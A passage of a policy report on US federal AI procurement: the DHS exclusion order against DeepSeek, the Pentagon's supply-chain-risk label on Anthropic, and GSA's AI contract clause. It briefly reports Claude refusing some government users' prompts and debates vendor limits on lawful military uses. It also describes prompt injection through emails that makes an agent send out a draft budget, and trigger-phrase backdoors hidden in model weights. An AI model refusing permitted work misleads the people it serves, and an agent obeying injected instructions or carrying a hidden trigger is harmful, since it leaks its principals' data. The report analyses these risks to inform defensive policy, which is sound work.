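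The recommendation goes to three officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Each can adopt, modify or decline it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The government publishes the resulting orders but not the recommendations. A supplier has 60 days after notice of an order to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The supplier need not be foreign. That court relied on a broad reading of the Act when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic, a US company, from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

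### What agencies and contractors must do

The order, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), covers the civilian executive branch, except for national security systems and systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from their purchasing, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products and any "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

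An agency that wanted to keep a product had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception. It needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and had to propose other safeguards. CISA, the cyber security agency within DHS, decides these requests.

Counted from 24 July, the 60 days agencies had to seek an exception ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the order to 26 June, which would make the deadline earlier, but *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places it in July. Agencies presumably received the order when the secretary signed it, so they had time to apply. A contractor that learned of the order from the Federal Register was too late to ask its agency to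 seek an exception for its product.

The order requires agencies to remove the products "immediately" or seek an exception, but it sets no completion date. It also encourages them to monitor network traffic and keep more detailed logs until removal is complete, so DHS evidently expected the work to take time. A week later DHS signed a similar order against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software, and gave agencies 180 days, until 27 January 2027. An auditor can check on that date whether an agency has complied. The DeepSeek order's "immediately" sounds stricter but is harder to enforce, because it is unclear when an agency that has started the work is late.

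Contractors face a different timetable. The law firm Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026) explains that, under the standard contract clause, a DHS order applies to civilian contracts issued after the order becomes public, and to older contracts only if the agency modifies them. Keeping the DeepSeek order secret therefore delayed its effect on contractors by about three months. The clause also requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" when a new order might affect their supply chains. A contractor that finds a covered product, including one from a subcontractor, must report it within three business days.

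Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party uses of DeepSeek a major tracking challenge. An agency may buy a document-search tool from a reseller without knowing which model the tool's maker uses, and the maker can change the model later.

The phrase "developed using" adds to the difficulty. It could be read to cover an ordinary payroll program if a programmer used DeepSeek's chatbot to write part of it, even though no DeepSeek model runs inside the program. Contractors had a similar problem with an earlier Acronis order. The National Law Review wrote that they could only speculate about what counted as prohibited "use".

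The reports give no count of DeepSeek products found or removed, so it is unknown how much the order reduced the agencies' exposure. Some agencies had already blocked DeepSeek on their own authority, as the Commerce Department confirmed in 2025. For them, the order probably helps mainly by covering third-party products, which a block on DeepSeek's app and website would miss.

### Which of the grounds DeepSeek could fix

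DHS gave several reasons for the order. The table lists them, with an assessment of whether DeepSeek could resolve each one and whether the reason still applies when someone else runs a copy of the model in the United States.

| Ground in the order | Could DeepSeek fix it? | Does it apply to a copy on an American server? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the state broad access to private companies' systems | It could move the servers, but it cannot change the law | No, if no data goes to DeepSeek |
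| Creating an account hands over personal information, and the service may track users | Largely, by collecting less | No, because users need no DeepSeek account |
| Prompts may carry sensitive government data to China | Only by processing them where neither its staff in China nor the Chinese state could get them | No, if the operator keeps the prompts |
| The iPhone app has several critical vulnerabilities | Yes, with software updates | No, because users do not need the app |
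| The models may contain malware or other security flaws | Partly; it can fix known flaws but cannot prove that there are no hidden ones | Yes |

The flaws in the app are the easiest to fix. DHS relied on an analysis by the mobile security firm NowSecure, which gives DeepSeek's programmers specific problems to work on. The data collection is also partly a matter of design. Johnson observes that some of these privacy concerns could apply to American models too, since any hosted chatbot receives its users' prompts. DeepSeek differs from American companies in which government can demand that data from it.

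Reports of the order mention no fixes that would end the exclusion. Even if DeepSeek fixed every flaw in its app, it would still be a Chinese company subject to Chinese law. The order therefore gives DeepSeek little reason to make even the easy fixes, especially since it probably earned little from US civilian agencies. It may still make them for its other customers.

### A DeepSeek model on an American server

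The order is hardest to justify when the model runs entirely outside DeepSeek's control. Suppose a contractor downloads a DeepSeek model to its own server in Ohio and uses it to build an agent that summarizes email for a civilian agency. The contractor blocks all connections from the server except those to the agency, so DeepSeek receives no data that the Chinese government could demand.

The remaining concern is the model itself. Conventional malware is the smaller part of that concern, because the weights are numbers and the contractor can store them in a file format that cannot carry executable code.

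Hidden behavior is harder to exclude. A developer could train a model to work normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then to produce harmful output. A chatbot might give a misleading answer, while an agent with access to a mailbox and a shared drive might issue a command to send out the budget. Nobody can yet rule out such behavior by inspecting the model's weights, and tests may never include the phrase that triggers it. None of the accounts of the order cites evidence that DeepSeek has done this.

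The safeguards against prompt injection would also limit this damage. If the agent cannot write to outside addresses without an official's approval, a hidden instruction in the weights can do no more harm than one in an email. DeepSeek also cannot change the downloaded copy, so the contractor can test it and know that the same weights will be running next month. A hosted model lacks this advantage because its operator, Chinese or American, can replace it overnight.

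The order appears to cover the Ohio agent anyway, because it is a third-party product built on a DeepSeek model. The practical case for so broad a rule is that DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers, and a contractor could switch to that service by changing settings without the agency noticing. A simple ban spares agencies from inspecting every contractor's setup. However, they also lose a model they could run under their own control, unless they can show a compelling need for it.

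DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. Johnson says American officials have also worried about open models from Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Under this order alone, the contractor could replace DeepSeek's model with Kimi and keep selling the agent, which would raise the same worry about hidden behavior. Other rules might still prevent the switch, since the General Services Administration's contract clause also addresses foreign control of open models.

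The order gives a company like the Ohio contractor a commercial reason to change its product, either by switching models for every customer or by keeping a separate version for government. But the replacement model only has to come from a different developer. It does not have to resist prompt injection better, so the agent could comply fully and still become less secure.

### Kaspersky and Acronis

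Kaspersky tried to overcome the objection to its origin by announcing in 2018, the year after the DHS directive, that it would move the storage and processing of many foreign customers' data to Switzerland. It also opened a center there where outsiders could examine its source code. These changes benefited ordinary customers as well as governments, so they are a case of spillover, although the company was also trying to reassure private buyers. They did not persuade the US government, which in 2024 banned sales of Kaspersky software to anyone in the country.

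Acronis broke with Russia more fully. It left the country in early 2022 and a Swedish buyer later acquired it, according to CNews' *Бегство из России не помогло* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence nevertheless excluded it from intelligence contracts in the first order published under the 2018 Act. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that the order took effect on 11 July 2025, became public on 18 September and has no end date. Federal scrutiny of the company's Russian ties lasted through several administrations, according to DiMolfetta's *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (2026).

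DHS extended the exclusion to civilian agencies on 31 July 2026 and published that order on 30 October. In explaining it, DHS stressed that the company's backup and security tools have privileged or "root" access to customers' computers. The tools can see and control nearly everything on a machine, much like an AI agent with broad permissions.

A good test result provides limited assurance when the vendor has such access, because the vendor can send an update the next day, and a government with power over the vendor might be able to dictate what is in it. This is the best argument for excluding a supplier because of its ties to a foreign state, even when its product is well made. The argument applies fully to an agent that its vendor updates remotely, but much less to fixed weights on the buyer's own server.

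A product's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists outside attackers. A test of origin admits an American agent with poor defenses against prompt injection and excludes a Chinese agent with excellent ones. Excluding products for poor security would give both vendors a reason to improve and, unlike a test of origin, requirements to build to. A government can apply both tests.

### Earlier bans and DeepSeek's response

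Other governments restricted DeepSeek long before DHS did. The dates and grounds for the three US states below come from Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) and, for Virginia, from Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*.

| Government | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Data sent across borders and possible leaks |
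| Texas | 31 January 2025 | Data collection by a company with ties to the Chinese state |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Unacceptable security risk to government |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Data collection and possible leaks |
| New York | 10 February 2025 | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Possible Chinese access to data; unencrypted transmission; weak resistance to jailbreaking and harmful prompts |

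These governments acted within about two weeks of one another, more than seventeen months before DHS signed its order. They could move quickly because they were mostly setting rules for their own devices and networks. Virginia's order, for example, covers contractors only when they use state equipment or state wireless networks.

Virginia listed the most specific flaws, including unencrypted transmission and vulnerability to jailbreaking. Unencrypted transmission matters directly to a public employer because someone on the same network might read what an official types, though DeepSeek could fix this by encrypting the connection. Jailbreaking matters less to an employer. Even if DeepSeek had fixed all of these flaws, Virginia would still have objected to Chinese access to data.

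Bot Mutiny found no statement from DeepSeek in the DHS notice or in a report on it by the news site TechCrunch. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". That coverage appeared within two days of publication, too early to show whether DeepSeek would change anything.

South Korea offers better evidence, but it concerns a regulator. The country restricted DeepSeek on government computers, and its privacy commission also investigated the company's app. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025. The commission found that the app had sent prompts, without users' consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped those transfers and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. The commission had identified a specific fault, and DeepSeek could regain access to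 the whole South Korean market by correcting it.

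## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which already used Anthropic's Claude models, tried to make the company drop two limits in its terms of use on what Pentagon staff could do with Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The dispute did not begin with any security flaw.

### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

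Most of the detailed evidence comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received a FedRAMP authorization at the highest level for unclassified data, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

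Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

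Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says the company set a limit on fully autonomous weapons because it did not think current models were reliable enough for them, and on mass domestic surveillance because it considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added in emails to the Pentagon that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

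### The demand and the deadline

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's rivals.

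Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

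The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered that the company be labeled a supply chain risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. News of a Pentagon deal with OpenAI came within hours.

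Hegseth signed the formal label on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him that "we are very close here". On 5 or 6 March (accounts differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The legal basis of each step

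The government used two supply chain laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run weapons or gather intelligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) describes a separate determination, made the same day as the first, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Section 4713 is part of the 2018 Act that DHS later used against DeepSeek, but it lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without a recommendation from the security council.

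| Step | Legal basis | Whom it bound | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products | The post named no statute | All federal agencies | Blocked permanently by the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Every company that does business with the military | Blocked permanently by the California court |
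| Label under the 2010 law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Suppliers to national security systems | Set aside by the California court |
| Label under the 2018 Act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In court, the government read the 2010 label much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his post. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under a general license, they could even use it to write software for a national security system. The DeepSeek order, by contrast, covers products "developed using" DeepSeek.

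### Whether Claude posed a security risk

The Pentagon based its case for the 2010 label on a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it hands over a fixed model and cannot then access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, it has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it.

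The government offered no evidence against this and shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. This concern resembles the one about hidden behavior in DeepSeek's weights. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

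A more practical concern was that Claude might refuse an order. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one known case, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to enable that use. A military user has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse in the middle of an operation, but this concerns the tool's reliability rather than its resistance to attackers.

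Removing Claude therefore did not fix any identified security flaw. Whether it left an agency more or less vulnerable to attack depended on what replaced Claude. In the Gray Swan tests published in September, Anthropic's newest model resisted prompt injection better than its rivals, so an agency that moved an agent from Claude to a rival may have become easier to attack. The tests are only a rough guide, however, because they involved later models and commercial services.

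### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic went to court on 9 March, challenging the first three steps in California and the 2018 Act label in the D.C. Circuit. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over contract terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her order left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

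On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

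The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2010 law requires a risk from an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, even though they considered largely the same facts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but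 civilian agencies can use Claude.

### Civilian agencies after the ban

Many civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within days. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on a platform it runs for other agencies. The Treasury and the personnel office cut off access, and DHS leaders ordered firewall blocks. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS".

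Lin's March injunction freed agencies from Trump's order but did not require them to resume using Claude. In her August ruling, Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. The White House budget office was also preparing rules for agencies that wanted to use it. Mythos is especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which may explain why even a Pentagon agency wanted it. It is unclear how many of the agencies that cut off Claude have restored it.

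Relations have improved in other ways too. Anthropic has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws on surveillance and weapons, but neither can vote out a company's management. If each supplier of a general-purpose tool could rule out some lawful uses, the military's options would depend on those companies' policies. A vague limit might also cause a dispute during a military operation. The appeals court described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

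Michael also said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time when it needed an exception. An officer would have little time to wait for a vendor's approval during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product that is critical to a mission. He speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court.

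Anthropic's side can answer that a vendor knows its product's failures better than its customer does. A model may be too unreliable for a lawful use, and an error by an autonomous weapon may kill people. The law may also lag behind the technology. Officials could lawfully gather many separate pieces of information about people, and an AI system could combine them into detailed records of those people's lives at a scale no human staff could manage. A company that objects can refuse to take part, as an engineer can decline a job.

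These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon can insist on a supplier that accepts all lawful uses, and Anthropic can decline to be that supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work away from Claude. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

The government could accept either argument without making civilian agencies and private contractors cut ties with Anthropic too. The Pentagon's narrower concern was that ending its own contract would still leave Claude in products it buys from other companies. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already address risky subcontractors. The Pentagon could also keep Claude out of particular systems with a contract clause that contractors must pass on to their subcontractors, without labeling Anthropic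 a national security risk.

### What the companies did

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and went to court. It also offered to supply its models at nominal cost during the transition, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, so most of the pressure came from the threat to its other business.

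Contractors reacted before the courts ruled. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defense agency. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said that some members had to rebuild products they sold to the government.

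OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon, but employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, for which he later apologized.

The publicity may also have helped Anthropic. LightSource reported that Claude topped Apple's chart of free US apps on 28 February. By the time the company filed to go public, investors had valued it at $965 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. However, Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's growth after March because her injunction had suspended most of the measures. A vendor with fewer private customers might have been unable to refuse the Pentagon.

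### Whether the threat changed any vendor's terms

The Pentagon got Anthropic to loosen its terms mostly through ordinary bargaining. The company had agreed to drop most of its restrictions before Hegseth threatened it with exclusion, and the threat did not persuade it to drop the remaining two.

Anthropic has since revised its general usage policy, effective 12 November. The new version includes provisions on weapons development, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Nothing links this revision to the dispute.

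The effect on rivals is harder to judge. If Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised such objections, they had no comparable limits to give up. Lin described the measures as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic, which would work mainly by discouraging other vendors. A vendor might never propose a restriction it would otherwise have wanted, and outsiders would see no change in its terms. The January instruction and the "any lawful government purpose" license in the first draft of GSA's contract clause also gave vendors a commercial reason to accept all lawful uses.

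A government can therefore use the same purchasing power to demand stronger safeguards or fewer restrictions. These demands can conflict in an AI agent, because some safeguards work by making the agent refuse to act. If the finance ministry's contract required its agent to carry out every lawful instruction, a vendor might remove a check that blocks the agent from sending a draft budget to an outside address, since sending it may be lawful. The contract would need to preserve that check as a guard against prompt injection, while letting an authorized official override it.

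## The contract clause of the US General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US government's central buyer. It negotiates standard contracts with vendors, and other agencies order through them, so a term that GSA adds affects many agencies and vendors at once. Since 19 October 2026, GSA has required an AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in new contracts for products that rely on language models. The clause explicitly covers agents and, unlike the bans and approved lists, gives the vendor legal duties.

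### Discounts and two White House memos

GSA also negotiates government-wide discounts directly with software makers through OneGov, a program it began in April 2025. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their chat products for one dollar. At that price, agencies, like Congress, had little leverage through fees alone. The program has since reached smaller companies. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports an October agreement with a Maryland firm that will discount its licenses and pilot projects until 30 September 2028.

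The clause is based on two memos from the White House budget office, neither of which is mainly about attacks on AI agents. M-25-22, from April 2025, sets general rules for buying AI. It tells agencies to favor American products, avoid dependence on one vendor, and bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". It tells agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles" into contracts for language models, one on truthful answers and one on ideological neutrality, and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026.

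### From the first draft to the final text

GSA released its first draft on 6 March, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). That was five days before the M-26-04 deadline and a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of their vendors' "discretionary policies".

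This ban on refusals could have weakened agents' safeguards, as in the finance ministry's contract above, because the draft counted an agent's actions as outputs. Vendors did not have to retrain their models, so refusals trained into a model could stay, but safeguards in the surrounding software were at risk, such as a filter on outgoing mail or a step that asks for approval. A vendor could have replied that the draft also required it to prevent unauthorized disclosure of government data, but the draft did not rank either duty above the other.

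Vendors objected to many parts of the draft. GSA postponed the clause and took comments until 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). On 17 June, GSA published a second draft for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and received more than 75 responses.

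The final text came out in late September as a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A vendor that would have to redesign its product therefore has some reason to wait for that decision.

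The table compares the three versions. Its description of the June draft is based on Will; Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026); Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026); and comments by PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
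|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities of any kind | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases of products in which a language model is a material feature, including agents |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Screening of foreign ownership according to risk | Requirements on origin and foreign control, with an exception for some open models |
| Companies behind the main contractor | Main contractor answers for every provider of the AI system | Flow-down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
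| Record of an agent's steps | Summary of steps, with reasons for the choice of model | Disclosure of intermediate steps | Summary of the steps that the system records |
| Ideology | Commercial efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | The same principles | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | At any time |
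| Cost of removing the product | Vendor pays reasonable costs if the contract ends over the "unbiased AI principles" | Capped; written notice and a chance to correct before termination for cause | Capped at 25% of the order |

GSA made the clause easier for vendors to accept in most respects, but its change to suspension made the clause harder to accept. An agency no longer needs to cite a performance problem to order a suspension, and GSA removed the sentence that told the vendor how to end one.

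### Data, subcontractors and open models

According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final text covers language models, chatbots, agentic systems, AI-enabled document tools and similar systems if government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, decides otherwise.

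Because of that exception, the clause would not normally cover an agent that a consultant connects to her own mailbox while her firm helps a federal department with its budget. A stranger's email could make her agent send out the department's draft, just as it could with an agent inside the department. Other contract terms on confidentiality might still cover her agent.

Where the clause does apply, companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. GSA also protects what it calls government usage context, which means records generated by officials' use of the product that reveal how the government works. For example, a list of an agency's searches might show which company it is investigating, even if the list contains no official document.

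At the end of the contract, the vendor must delete the government's data and anything custom-made from it, including fine-tuned model weights, and document the deletion. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises buyers to ask for the format of the deletion record before signing, because a vendor might otherwise list only the uploaded files.

The flow-down requirement covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI and that handle government data. The main contractor must use its best efforts to vet them. To show compliance, it can use copies of the flowed-down terms, records of its own checks, and attestations from the subcontractors. It must also report any material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. In the March draft, a 72-hour limit applied to confirmed or suspected security incidents, which can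 happen without a breach of contract.

The clause defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. If a subcontractor uses such a model or another open-source component, the main contractor need not pass on the requirements about foreign origin and control. This exception does not cover open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not.

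The contractor in the DeepSeek example ran a Chinese model on a server in Ohio. If it switched to Kimi and hired another company to run the model, it would therefore have to pass the foreign-control terms on to that company. It would not have to do so if the new model were fully open.

The distinction matters for security. If a fully open model had hidden behavior of the kind described for DeepSeek's weights, outsiders might find the examples that taught it in the published training data, which they cannot do when a developer publishes only weights. But full publication does not by itself make an agent safer. Training datasets are too large for anyone to read in full, and a fully open model may still be easy to attack through prompt injection.

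### Notice, testing and suspension

The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens the product's guardrails or behavioral constraints, makes its output more biased, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects. The seven days start when the contractor discovers the problem, so the agency may already have used the changed product for weeks.

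Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. The March draft contained the same periods. At least one vendor already gives customers longer warning. As Zava notes, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, and named a replacement.

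The government may also run automated tests on the product "as deployed and configured" for its users, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. This right is valuable for agents because testing a model on its own cannot show whether a particular agent can reach the shared drive or whether its mail filter works.

For agents, the contractor must also provide a summary of the system's recorded actions, the models it used and the sources it retrieved. Zava reports that officials can obtain this summary through a documented programming interface, with an audit trail for administrators. The duty covers only functions the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the contract begins, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort basis and provide a temporary substitute.

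### An update that weakens an agent

Suppose a contractor sells a federal department an agent that sorts officials' email and drafts replies. The agent relies on a model that another company developed and hosts on its own servers. On 1 March the developer updates the model so that it completes more tasks without stopping to ask. The new version is also more likely to follow instructions hidden in emails.

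Officials' mail passes through the developer's servers, so the developer handles government data and the contractor must pass the clause on to the developer. The developer's engineers discover the problem on 5 March. If the developer takes seven days to tell the contractor and the contractor takes another seven to tell the department, the department learns of the problem on 19 March, when the weakened agent has been reading strangers' mail for 18 days.

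The department might also never receive a notice. If neither company tests for prompt injection, neither identifies the problem, and the seven days never begin. A company that tests carefully therefore has more to report than one that doesn't. The companies and the department might also disagree about whether a change is material. An agent that stops asking for approval has plainly lost a behavioral constraint, but a rise in successful attacks from 1% to 2% is harder to classify.

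Once the department knows, it can test the agent in its own configuration and suspend it the same day, which ends the department's exposure through the agent. The contractor may then return to the old version, if the developer still offers it, or add a filter that holds outgoing mail for approval. The clause helps less with the old version here than it would if the contractor controlled the model, because when a third party retires a model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

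If the contractor does nothing and the department terminates the order for cause, the contractor must pay for removing the agent, up to 25% of the order's value. That limit would be $100,000 on a $400,000 order and 25 cents on an order at the old promotional price of one dollar. The developer has no contract with the department and owes it nothing directly, though the contractor might try to recover its costs from the developer.

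If the developer corrects the hosted model, every customer who uses it benefits, whereas a filter that the contractor adds for this department protects only this department. The clause does not require the developer to correct the model. In deciding whether to do so, the developer would probably consider complaints from all its customers, not just the loss of one federal order.

### Which terms protect an agent's actions

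Four parts of the clause directly concern an agent's actions: the summary of those actions, the notice of weakened guardrails, the right to test and the right to suspend. The summary helps an agency investigate an attack, because a record of what the agent read just before it sent an email could point to a stranger's message as the cause. The other three let the agency find a weakness and stop using the product. None of the four requires the vendor to build a product that resists attack.

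The terms on ownership, deletion, usage context and access to data mainly protect the government from its vendors. They also reduce the harm if someone breaks into a vendor's servers, because those servers hold less government data. They do not protect against an agent that sends out a document through an official's own account.

The terms on accuracy and ideology have another aim, but the same testing right covers both them and security. The government may test for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. An agency could therefore use this right to run attacks like those in the Gray Swan collection, or it could test only for political bias.

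The March draft set no limit on what an agent may open or send, and it did not mention prompt injection. It required a means for the government to intervene but left the details open. Neither Will's account of the final text nor Zava's describes permission limits or prompt-injection tests. A short addition might require an agent to start with read-only access to named folders, hold messages to outside addresses until an official approves them, and be tested against a published set of injection attacks after each model update.

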